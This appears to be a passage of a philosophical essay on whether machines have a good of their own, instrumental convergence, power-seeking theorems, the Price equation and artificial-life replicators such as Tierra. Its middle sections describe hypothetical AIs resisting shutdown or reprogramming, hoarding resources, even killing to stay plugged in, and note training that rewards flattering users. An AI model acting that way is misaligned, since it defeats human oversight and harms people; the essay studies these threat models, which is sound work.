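A thermostat does nothing to maintain itself, so on the self-maintenance view nothing is good for it. Nothing is good for it on the experience view either. On the selected-function view some things are, because designers chose its sensor and switch to regulate temperature. Oddly, this means that a room at twenty degrees is good for the thermostat, and a clean sensor is good for it only because it helps keep the room at that temperature.

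The selected-function view gives a stranger answer for current language models. Training keeps changes that improve a model's predictions or please the people who rate its answers. If this counts as selection, pleasing users is good for the model itself, and so is flattering them where raters reward flattery. But Basl's definition requires selection among ancestors, and a training run mostly adjusts a single model. Building each new model from a company's most popular earlier one comes closer to meeting the definition.

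On the experience view, something can be good for a language model only if the model feels. Heylighen argues that it doesn't, because to feel is to experience a situation as affecting one's own life, and the model has no process of self-production that a prompt could support or threaten. He also reports that Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, seems to have become convinced that his Claude chatbot is conscious. If Dawkins were right, and some of the model's experiences were pleasant or unpleasant, things could be good for it even though it does not maintain itself. Heylighen can rule this out only if feeling requires a stake in one's own survival, and a supporter of the experience view need not accept that.

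The views differ most on a factory that still makes its own processors, pumps and repair robots after the last customer has gone. Bruckner's closest case is Tessler, an imaginary self-driving car that has no feelings but can charge itself, change its own brake fluid and drive to a service station when it needs a new part. He argues that if people died out and left thousands of Tesslers behind, driving off a cliff would still be bad for a Tessler. But Tessler doesn't make its own brakes, and with people gone there may be nobody at the service station. Maturana and Varela's definition would exclude Tessler because it requires a system to produce its own components.

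The factory would meet that stricter definition because it makes the parts that make it. If its robots replace pumps that are about to fail, it also has something like Di Paolo's adaptivity. Heylighen's point about staff no longer applies, because the factory has none. The factory may still be less fragile than an organism. An organism dies when its self-production stops, while a factory might stand idle for a year and start again. But being able to restart can't rule out having a good, since some bacteria revive after years in a freezer.

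Even if the factory has a good of its own on this view, its robots may not. Unlike a cell in an animal, a repair robot doesn't make its own components, so taken alone it is as allopoietic as a language model. Melting down a worn robot to make two new ones could then be good for the factory without being bad for the robot.

But the factory's designers chose its parts so that it would supply customers. On the selected-function view, a factory that now makes only its own spares is failing at its function, however smoothly it runs. Upkeep would become an end in its own right only after enough rounds of selection in which self-maintaining factories outlasted or outbred the others. Godfrey-Smith has argued elsewhere that only fairly recent selection determines a function, which would make the change come sooner.

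On the experience view, the factory could grow to cover a continent and nothing would have gone well for anyone, unless some part of it could feel. Moosavi's position is harder to apply. If an artifact's functions depend on people's ends, the factory's functions should cease when its last customer is gone. Yet an engineer who found it still running would struggle to describe it without saying that the pumps are for cooling, and only the factory is left to benefit from that cooling. Moosavi admits that the argument cannot independently establish which things have interests.

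### Could a population have a good of its own?

Ellen writes about what is valuable to the population, which might differ from what is valuable to any machine in it. The spread of the short-lived, hard-driven repair robots might count as a success for their lineage, although no robot is better off. Environmental philosophers likewise disagree about whether species and ecosystems have a good of their own. In *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, Dussault discusses Wayne Sumner's criticism of attempts to derive such a good from biological functions.

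Basl's definition refers to selection among individuals, so competition between robots would give ends to the robots but not to the population. If we extended the definition to populations, a population would have ends only if whole populations had competed and some had outlasted others. Rival machine sites might meet this condition, but a single worldwide system that had never had rivals or predecessors would not, even if selection among its components had filled it with parts that promote growth.

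On the self-maintenance view, how machines are connected matters more than how many there are. Mines, smelters and robots that make one another's parts could together form one self-producing whole, whereas a thousand robots that merely compete for the same batteries do not. It can still be unclear where such a whole ends. If two sites exchange spare parts, closing one might damage a single whole or end one of two separate wholes, and the definition of autopoiesis doesn't settle which.

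On the experience view, a population has no feelings apart from those of its members, so its good can only be the sum of theirs. If none of them feels anything, nothing is good for the population, however large it is.

### From "selection favours growth" to "growth is good"

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued that more evolved conduct is better conduct. G. E. Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "fittest" means only fittest to survive, and that we can always ask whether what has evolved is good. Spencer's case also rested on his view that evolved conduct brings more pleasure than pain. Someone making the same argument about machines would need to show that machines feel pleasure.

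Basl's argument is more careful, because it concerns only what is good for the individual. Moosavi replies that it still takes two steps that don't follow, first inferring from a thing's history of selection that it has an end, and then that achieving this end benefits it. Mark Bedau's example of a stick floating down a river shows the problem. The stick brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but the stick isn't there in order to make backwash, and it gains nothing by staying. Similarly, fast growth can explain why a machine design has become common without showing that growth benefits any machine.

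The self-maintenance view doesn't supply the missing premise, because it makes only continuing to exist good for the system. A factory that replaces every worn part but never grows still maintains itself. Growth would be good for the factory only where it helps the factory last, for instance by giving it a spare power station. Heylighen treats growth and reproduction, along with survival, as aspects of self-production, and says that evolution gave organisms a drive to expand as well as to maintain themselves. But Maturana and Varela's definition requires only that a system keep producing its components. If we add growth to the definition because natural selection favoured organisms that grew, we face Moore's question again.

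Even if growth were good for the machines, that might not give anyone a reason to promote it. Rosati thinks facts about welfare always give people some reason to act, or at least not to interfere. Bruckner doubts this, because a successful robbery may be good for the robber without giving anyone a reason to help. He thinks any reasons that came from the welfare of unfeeling machines would be extremely weak. Basl thinks the interests of artifacts have no moral weight. He imagines the last woman on Earth destroying her remaining machines before she dies, and thinks she has no obligation to spare them. Moosavi agrees, but points out that she would also be free to destroy them if they had no interests.

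## Would capable machines seek survival and resources even without selection?

A machine could pursue growth even if growth did not benefit the machine itself. It would only need a goal that growth helps achieve and enough intelligence to see the connection. A single machine with no ancestors, rivals or copies might then guard its power supply and look for more processors. If so, we could say something about what motivates machines, which is Ellen's second question, without appealing to selection.

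This idea is called instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to another goal. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals will share instrumental goals such as survival and acquiring resources.

### Omohundro's drives

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early case that capable machines would seek survival and resources even without selection in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in a conference volume in 2008). He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

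The robot would try to improve itself. A single change that made its search algorithm faster would improve its play in every later game. To make such changes without breaking anything, it would need an accurate model of its own workings. Omohundro argued in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that barriers to self-improvement wouldn't stop it for long. A robot with no access to its own code could build another machine to run the improved program.

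A robot that plans to rewrite itself has to know what it is trying to achieve. Omohundro therefore expects it to state its goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and to choose the action with the highest expected utility. He also uses an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Rivals can exploit an agent with circular preferences like these, so the agent benefits from eliminating such preferences.

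The robot would also protect its goal. If someone reprogrammed it to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a bad outcome by its current goal. Omohundro allows a few exceptions, such as a robot that adopts a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it and shows this goal to its rivals to deter them.

The robot's behavior depends on how its designers word the goal. The robot presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and raise the number directly. A robot whose goal is to win actual games gains nothing from a false count, and has a reason to keep the count accurate.

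A robot whose goal is to win at chess has a reason to protect itself, because it can't win games if it is unplugged. Omohundro makes this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes what such a robot might do. It might store its data in several places, or copy itself so that losing one body matters less. If a roboticist kept trying to unplug it, it might kill him, since nothing in its goal rules out murder.

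Finally, the robot would acquire resources and use them efficiently. More computing power would let it search further ahead, and with more money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. Its goal includes no preference for earning the money over robbing a bank.

All three of Ellen's factors appear in this story. Self-protection corresponds to maintenance, self-improvement to capacity, and copying and acquiring resources to increase. But the robot values these only because they help it win games. If it could win more games by scrapping itself and leaving its processors to a better player, doing so would serve its goal. Goal protection has no counterpart among Ellen's factors, because selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not a lineage keeps its original goals.

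### Bostrom's list and its exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might therefore care only about counting grains of sand. But he argued that we might still predict some of its behaviour, because some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

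Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. Filing a tax return helps people with all sorts of goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. He is also more careful than Omohundro about exceptions. An agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and its survival would help achieve that goal. Better thinking has drawbacks as well as benefits. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. An agent also loses little by having somewhat inconsistent beliefs about probabilities if it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

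Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goal is more fundamental than survival. A program that can move between bodies and duplicate itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. He imagines a population of such programs swapping memories and skills until it resembles a "functional soup" more than a society of individuals. He suggests that for some purposes we should then distinguish its members by their final goals. A thousand robots working for one goal could then count as a single member of the population.

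He argues that even an agent with a limited goal can have reason to seek more resources. Suppose an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, even a tiny gain is a reason to continue. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use material from other stars to defend it.

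However, this argument for unlimited expansion depends on the machine having no serious rivals and needing very few resources to expand. Bostrom says that a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything, and that dealing with other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. His prediction about resources is therefore least certain for a population of competing machines.

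### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this reasoning with Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making a sequence of choices. The model has states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the next state matters, and at 1 only the long-run average.

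They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over many things it might want:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

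A hypothetical repair robot in a corridor can either press a switch that shuts it down for good or walk on and settle permanently in hall A, B or C. We draw a reward for each of these four end states independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that maximizes its long-run average reward will choose the end state with the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best in one case in four and walking on is best in the other three.

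Walking on also leads to more power. The average of a single draw is 1/2, so that is the power of being shut down, whereas the average of the highest of three draws is 3/4. (This equals the probability of three in four only because the rewards are evenly spread. A different distribution would change the power but not the probability, as long as ties are impossible.)

Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require random rewards, however. When they say "most" reward functions, they mean most of the versions you get by taking a reward function and swapping which states get which rewards. For example, any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so walking on is best in the other 18.

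Their main theorem covers much larger problems. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling states can turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. If the two sets also don't overlap with the remaining outcomes, then for most reward functions, in the sense just described, an agent that maximises its average reward will do at least as well by ending up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single outcome that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it whenever there are several other places to settle. For instance, most reward functions would lead Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts, even if they were unrelated to the game's usual score.

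The answer in the corridor example depends on its assumptions. A robot with γ at 0 compares shutdown only with the next stretch of corridor, so it walks on half the time. If the three halls always have the same reward, there are only two draws, and the robot again walks on half the time. If the designers fix the reward for shutdown at 0.9, walking on is best only when at least one hall has a reward above 0.9, which happens about 27% of the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, but think it may be hard to find rewards that create no bad incentives.

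The theorem covers where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, so the formal case is stronger for survival than for accumulating resources.

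The result is also about optimal policies, which engineers don't build. They adjust a network until it scores well in the situations it meets during training. If nobody reaches for the off switch in those situations, a network can get an excellent score without learning anything about the switch. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex tasks and that agents can observe only part of most real environments. They expect the main conclusions to carry over but say they haven't proved that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

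One of their own examples shows how much an agent's power can depend on whether it plans perfectly or learns by trial and error. The agent can go left, where it easily finds two outcomes, or right, where there are three. On the right, there are an astronomical number of actions, and almost all of them lead to the same outcome. Only one action leads to each of the other two. A perfect planner has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two hidden outcomes, so in practice it has more power on the left.

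### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program could never behave as in Omohundro's example, because its goal has meaning only within the moves and positions that its designers gave it to search, and these don't include guarding its plug. This is right about ordinary chess programs, however fast the computer. But Omohundro is describing a robot whose model of the world includes plugs and people. So Omohundro's argument applies only to machines that can represent their own shutdown and act on it, which a robot in charge of a factory's power supply would probably have to do.

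People are a harder case for Omohundro, since they have goals and know about death and money. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that humans don't maximise expected utility and rarely try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. If an AI could have any motive a human can have, at least some possible AIs would lack the drives too. Omohundro could answer that people can't rewrite their brains, and that most try to stay alive and earn a living. Still, the human example suggests that the drives depend on how an agent makes decisions as well as on its intelligence.

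The philosopher David Thorstad identifies the step at which this matters. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

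An agent with several goals may refuse to advance one of them if doing so would set back the others too much. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which might serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

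Thorstad argues that neither Turner and colleagues' theorem nor the informal arguments establish the claim about disempowerment. He accepts that training can produce goals nobody intended. For example, one agent that learned to open chests with keys then collected keys and ignored the chests. But he doubts that systems that have learned from most of human knowledge would make errors large enough to lead to disempowerment. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not reliably predict what it would do over months of work with real tools.

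Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophe, though. A machine population could put much of its effort into upkeep and expansion even if every member had scruples, just as most people spend much of their lives earning money without robbing anyone. His criticism leaves this milder prediction largely intact, and he says that he hopes to be paid every month himself.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow questions how strong even the milder tendency is. He used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", but no guarantees. The second bias resembles the corridor case, where the robot usually walks on but shuts down a quarter of the time. A bias of this size would be little help in predicting what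 one machine will do, but it would be easy to see in a population of a million.

*The Veto Variable* replies that the case against shutdown doesn't depend on a bias. If a goal requires an agent to run for a certain time, shutting it down early must reduce how much of the goal it achieves, whatever other agents want. This is true, but early shutdown is bound to be a loss only when the agent's own continued work is part of the goal, or when nobody else would do the work as well. Suppose a repair robot wants the site's fault reports cleared and doesn't mind who clears them. If a newer robot would do the job faster with the same battery, the old robot should hand it over.

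Options can also be hard to rank by power. A robot with plenty of electricity and few tools may be more or less powerful than one with plenty of tools and little electricity, depending on what the robots want to do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the convergence claim contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because we often can't compare options without knowing something about the agent's final goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This seems plausible, since an agent that can have both the tools and the electricity doesn't need to choose between them.

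Critics have also raised what they call a timing problem for goal protection. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but once the chess robot has given up chess, it no longer has that goal. Bostrom's argument applies to the moment before the change, when the robot still wants games of chess in the future and can foresee that a robot without this goal will play fewer. I think this is enough to make giving up the goal irrational for a planner that ranks whole futures by the number of games in them. It is less clear that every intelligent agent has to plan this way, and one whose goals concern only what it is doing now would have no reason to protect them.

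### Could any machine do the calculation?

Heylighen objects that the kind of agent in these arguments is physically impossible. To maximise paperclips, a machine would have to work out how every possible course of action affects their number. But the number of possible sequences of actions grows so quickly that a computer made from every particle in the universe couldn't check them all. Broad instrumental goals make this worse. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, as well as every person. It would also have to consider how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites brings more rust.

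Heylighen concludes that real intelligence has to work differently. Animals and people narrow down their options with many partly conflicting values, each of which responds to particular circumstances. Hunger makes us eat, and when we are less hungry, the wish to lose weight takes over. No single value controls everything, so each limits the excesses of the others. He thinks language models have picked up something similar from human writing, and that forcing a model to maximise a single quantity would make it less intelligent.

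The point about computation is correct, but instrumental convergence doesn't require perfect calculation. No chess program can search every possible game, yet good ones protect their queens, because having a queen tends to help in positions too complicated to analyse fully. "Keep the power on" and "have spare parts in stock" are similar rules of thumb. An agent that can't foresee which obstacles it will meet has more reason to hold reserves that would help with most of them. Heylighen's argument therefore makes a machine that removes all obstacles less likely, but it may make one that stockpiles electricity more likely.

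His point about conflicting values is more damaging. If a machine chooses between plans by several standards, getting more electricity is just one consideration, and concern for the neighbours might outweigh it. This fits with Thorstad's point about robbing banks. But it depends on which values the machine has, because several values that are all unrelated to people would restrain one another without protecting anyone.

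### Planning compared with selection

Landry and Ellen's theory and Omohundro's make similar predictions for different reasons. Omohundro's argument applies even to a single, newly built machine, provided it has goals and chooses between actions by predicting their consequences. Selection requires many variants, inheritance and time, but no foresight, as Spiegelman's RNA shows.

Bostrom argues that we could reasonably expect an evolved alien to care about food, injury and its offspring, but that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a robot sent out for coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it avoids trucks because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. In people, a survival instinct produces the same behavior. The page adds that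 the danger comes from the behavior, not the reason for it.

The reason a machine seeks survival or resources affects what it does when circumstances change, though it may not matter to someone whose farm is in the way of a new solar plant. Suppose a repair robot resists anyone who tries to remove its battery. To find out why, an investigator could arrange things so that shutting down serves the robot's goal, perhaps by bringing in a better robot that needs the same battery. If the robot's only goal is to have the fault reports cleared, and it understands the situation, it should give up the battery. If selection has built in a fixed habit of resisting, because robots that kept their batteries left more successors, it should keep resisting.

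A threat that none of the robot's ancestors met would also help distinguish planning from selection. Omohundro observes that evolution and markets can remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, while a machine that examines its own design can look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. If the robot prepares for a new kind of attack after only reading about it, that suggests planning, whereas defences that improve only over several generations, after vulnerable designs have died out, suggest selection.

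The investigator could also build a robot from a new design, with no history of copying, and give it a goal and a good model of its surroundings. If this robot collects spare batteries, selection among robots can't explain why. The case for planning becomes even stronger if only more capable versions develop the habit. Bostrom would expect this pattern because more intelligent agents are better at recognising what is useful to them.

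Sometimes the two accounts predict opposite behaviour. In the earlier example of the gentle and hard-driven robots, selection favoured the hard-driven ones, whose joints overheat and fail after two years, because they multiplied faster. A robot that wanted to clear as many reports as possible itself, and could choose how hard to work, might slow down to make its joints last ten years. If hard-driven robots took over the population while each tried to slow down, we would know that selection caused the spread and that the robots' motives opposed it.

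These tests work best on machines with a known history and a goal that somebody can read. Current language models are much harder to interpret, because training already selects among possible behaviours and the models learn from text by people who mostly want to stay alive. A model that acts to preserve itself may therefore be planning, following a habit that training rewarded, or imitating people.

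Each of the two processes can also lead to the other. A planner that copies itself for safety creates a population, and if the copies vary, selection can begin among them. Selection may also favour planners where foresight helps a design to spread. When both processes are at work, changing the robots' goals would remove their reasons for hoarding batteries, but hoarding could return if the factories kept copying the robots with the most batteries.

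## How can selection favour growth that nobody designed?

If factories keep copying the robots that hold the most batteries, next year's average robot will hold more batteries, whatever the robots are trying to do. In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation for the size of such changes. It works for robots as well as animals, because it requires only that we can match each member of a later population to the earlier members it came from.

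### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types of machine. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, and its numbers multiply by wᵢ in a year, counting survivors as well as new machines. Each machine has a measurable trait z, such as the number of batteries it holds, with value zᵢ for type i. Let W and Z be the averages of w and z across the population.

After a year, the descendants of type i make up a share qᵢwᵢ/W of the population. They may differ from their parents, so let their average trait be zᵢ + dᵢ. To get the new average, we multiply each share by its trait and add up the results over all the types, which is what the symbol Σ means:

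new Z = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/W)(zᵢ + dᵢ)

If we subtract the old average, the change has two parts:

ΔZ = [Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/W)zᵢ − Z] + Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/W)dᵢ

The part in square brackets is a covariance. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Relative fitness, w/W, always averages 1, so the product of the averages is just Z. Writing E for an average over the original population, we get the Price equation:

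ΔZ = Cov(w/W, z) + E[(w/W)d]

The covariance is the effect of selection. It is positive if machines with more of the trait tend to multiply faster, negative if they tend to multiply more slowly, and zero if neither. The other term is the change during transmission, which includes anything that makes descendants differ from their parents, such as copying errors or redesign by engineers. Parents with more descendants count for more in this term. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation in much the same way before modelling AIs that design their successors.

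Suppose variant A does no work for people and multiplies by 1.10 a year. Variant B works for people two hours a day, which leaves it less capacity for making new machines, so it multiplies by only 1.08. If half the machines are of each variant, the average machine works for people one hour a day. With two types, the size of the covariance is the product of their shares, the difference in their relative fitness and the difference in their traits. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.02/1.09) × 2 hours, or about 33 seconds. The covariance is negative because the machines that do more for people multiply more slowly. If copying is exact, the average falls to 59 minutes and 27 seconds after a year.

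Now suppose that each year engineers send out an update that makes every machine work for people one minute longer. The transmission term is then plus 60 seconds, and the average rises by 27 seconds even though selection is pushing it down. So people could keep a trait that selection opposes, as long as they kept changing the machines faster than selection changed the population.

The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance then becomes the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which can't be negative. So if offspring always match their parents, the average rate of multiplication rises as long as the machines differ in it. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem, after the statistician Ronald Fisher, who published it in 1930. Selection favours growth that nobody designed in the precise sense that the average machine multiplies faster each year, even though no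 individual machine has become any faster.

But Harris shows that the theorem no longer holds when mutation is common. If a design multiplies quickly only when every part is exactly right, most of its imperfect copies will do badly, and a slower design that tolerates errors can win. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because a broad, low hill of fitness beats a tall, narrow peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that it happens.

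Some researchers think the Price equation is empty. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, says he was probably the first to call the equation a mathematical tautology, and that he didn't mean it as a criticism. A lot of mathematics consists of rewriting quantities in more useful forms, and the Price equation's form separates selection from everything else.

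Frank is right about that, but the equation doesn't explain why one machine multiplies faster than another. We have to learn that from the machines and their surroundings. The equation also describes only one step. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that it can't be applied year after year using averages alone, because the next change depends on the full distribution of traits. But if there are only two variants and their growth rates are fixed, their shares give the full distribution, so we can calculate those shares over any number of years.

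### How long would a takeover last?

Suppose A starts with 1% of the population. If every A machine has a trait value of 1 and every B machine has 0, the average trait value is A's share. As *The Price equation program* (2018) explains, the change in that share then equals the trait's covariance with fitness. In the first year, A's share rises from 1% to about 1.018%.

The ratio of A to B grows each year by a factor of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185. For A's share to rise from 1% to 99%, the ratio has to go from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.10/1.08) years, or about 500. If A multiplied by 1.5 a year and B by 1.2, the ratio would grow by a quarter each year, and A would reach 99% in about 41 years.

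People could cancel A's advantage by removing some of its machines. In a year, 10,000 A machines become 11,000. Removing 200 of these, about 1.8%, leaves 10,800, so A has grown by 8%, the same as B. In the faster case, 10,000 machines become 15,000, and people would have to remove 3,000 of them, or 20%. The percentage is the same however common A is, but the work grows with the number of machines. If A started the year with half a million, people would have to find and remove 10,000 at the end of it.

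The inspectors would also have to tell the two variants apart. If they removed 1.8% of all machines at random, both variants would grow more slowly and the ratio between them would increase exactly as before.

Among other things, this model leaves out limits on metal. In 500 years at 8% a year, a single B machine would have about 52 quadrillion descendants, so the machines would run out of metal long before A had taken over. If the shortage slowed both variants in the same proportion, the ratio of A to B would keep growing. But if A grew faster by using more metal, the shortage could remove its advantage.

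The model also keeps the growth rates fixed for centuries, though engineers would presumably redesign the machines many times in that period. A's growth rate may also depend on B. If people supply electricity in return for B's services and A simply uses the same grid, A could lose its power supply as B becomes rare. Finally, the model leaves out accidents. When only one A machine exists, a single flood can end the variant, however fast it would have multiplied.

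### Parasites in Tierra

In the A and B example, we decided in advance which variant would grow faster. Researchers in artificial life have instead built systems in which programs compete for computer memory or processing time, and waited to see what would spread.

The best-known early system is Tierra, built by the biologist Thomas Ray. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he wrote one program, the ancestor, whose 80 instructions did nothing except copy themselves. He put it in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions and gave each copy a small slice of processor time in turn. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray added mutations by changing about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and making rarer changes elsewhere. He ran the system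 on a simulated computer, partly because evolving programs that escaped onto real machines might be hard to eradicate.

A program became common if it copied itself quickly enough to replace the copies the reaper deleted, and nobody scored the programs.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The ancestor used short patterns of instructions as markers, including one at its end and one at the start of its copying routine. A single changed bit could turn the copying marker into an end marker, so that the program measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine. But programs in Tierra could run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring used the copying routine of any complete program nearby.

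The parasite shows that more copies don't have to mean more capacity. It had lost 44% of the ancestor's code, including the part needed to copy itself, but being shorter made it faster to copy. Ellen expects increase and capacity to reinforce each other, but here losing capacity helped the parasite increase.

The parasite's advantage also depended on which other programs were around. When complete programs became scarce, most parasites couldn't find a copying routine and died, which allowed the complete programs to recover. The two types rose and fell in cycles and, unlike A, neither took over permanently. Ray also ran 20 sizes of complete program against one another, and only the eight smallest survived. When he added the parasite to the same 20, 16 sizes survived, counting the parasite.

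Other programs evolved defences. Some with 79 instructions resisted the original parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite got around their resistance. Others, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, took control of a parasite's processor when it borrowed their copying routine and made it copy them instead. They drove the parasites to extinction. After that, most programs had close relatives as neighbours, and 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar ones. Cheaters with 27 instructions then got between them and intercepted the control they passed to each other.

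The same ancestor could have larger or smaller descendants, depending on how Ray set the operating system to share out processor time. If every program got the same amount, selection favoured short ones, because they needed fewer steps to copy themselves. In 1992 the University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the shortest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. When Ray gave longer programs more time per instruction, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000.

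Programs that grew longer didn't necessarily do more. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how much of the code affected behaviour for each of the programs in a run of six billion instructions. The ancestor had the equivalent of about 70 useful instructions. Some later programs were over 500 instructions long, but he found no increase in complexity over the run, and one late program with 397 instructions had the equivalent of only 34 useful ones. He suggests that programs quickly run out of new things to do in such a simple environment.

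In Avida, a later system, programs could reproduce faster by solving computational problems that the user had chosen, according to *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017). Selection could therefore favour programs that solved these problems in addition to copying themselves.

Ray designed Tierra's first replicator, its reaper and its rules for sharing processor time, but the parasites and cheaters evolved without being designed. This shows that selection can produce new ways to multiply. Tierra can't show how multiplication starts when nobody has written a program that copies itself.

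### Replicators from random code

Other researchers had already seen replicators appear without anyone writing them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Nils Barricelli in which self-copying structures arose from populations of simple interacting elements. The most detailed recent study is *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024).

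A run usually started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language, called BFF, had ten instructions, and the computer ignored most other bytes. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into a single 128-byte program and ran it for up to 8,192 steps. A program could rewrite its own code and its partner's, so the two halves had often changed by the time the computer separated them and returned them to the population. There was no goal or score, and the number of programs never changed.

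At first, the population was mostly random bytes. Then in some runs, a program appeared that copied its own bytes over whichever partner came after it. Its copies did the same to their partners, and many similar programs replaced the random bytes. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the population, since many copies of the same code compress to a much smaller size than random bytes. Of 1,000 runs, 40% had a takeover within 16,000 epochs.

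The researchers then tested whether the replicators had simply been present by chance among the starting strings. When they stopped runs after 128 epochs, only three in 1,000 had a takeover. When they put one working replicator into a random population, 22% of runs had a takeover in the same number of epochs. Even a working replicator usually failed to take over in that time, often because another program overwrote it first, which is the kind of accident the A and B model leaves out.

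Takeovers were about as common without random mutation as with it, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other. Two years later, some of the same researchers published evidence against this in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They developed a test that could identify a replicator as soon as it appeared, even if it never spread, which let them distinguish the origin of replicators from their takeover.

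On average, the interacting programs produced their first replicator after about five million programs had gone through the test. Drawing completely random programs took about 29 million. But when the researchers drew bytes so that half were working instructions, it took only about 450,000, and a further adjustment that helped programs copy to the right place reduced that to about 94,000. The researchers concluded that interaction between programs isn't an especially good way to find replicators. But a replicator can take over only if programs interact, because otherwise it can't overwrite anything.

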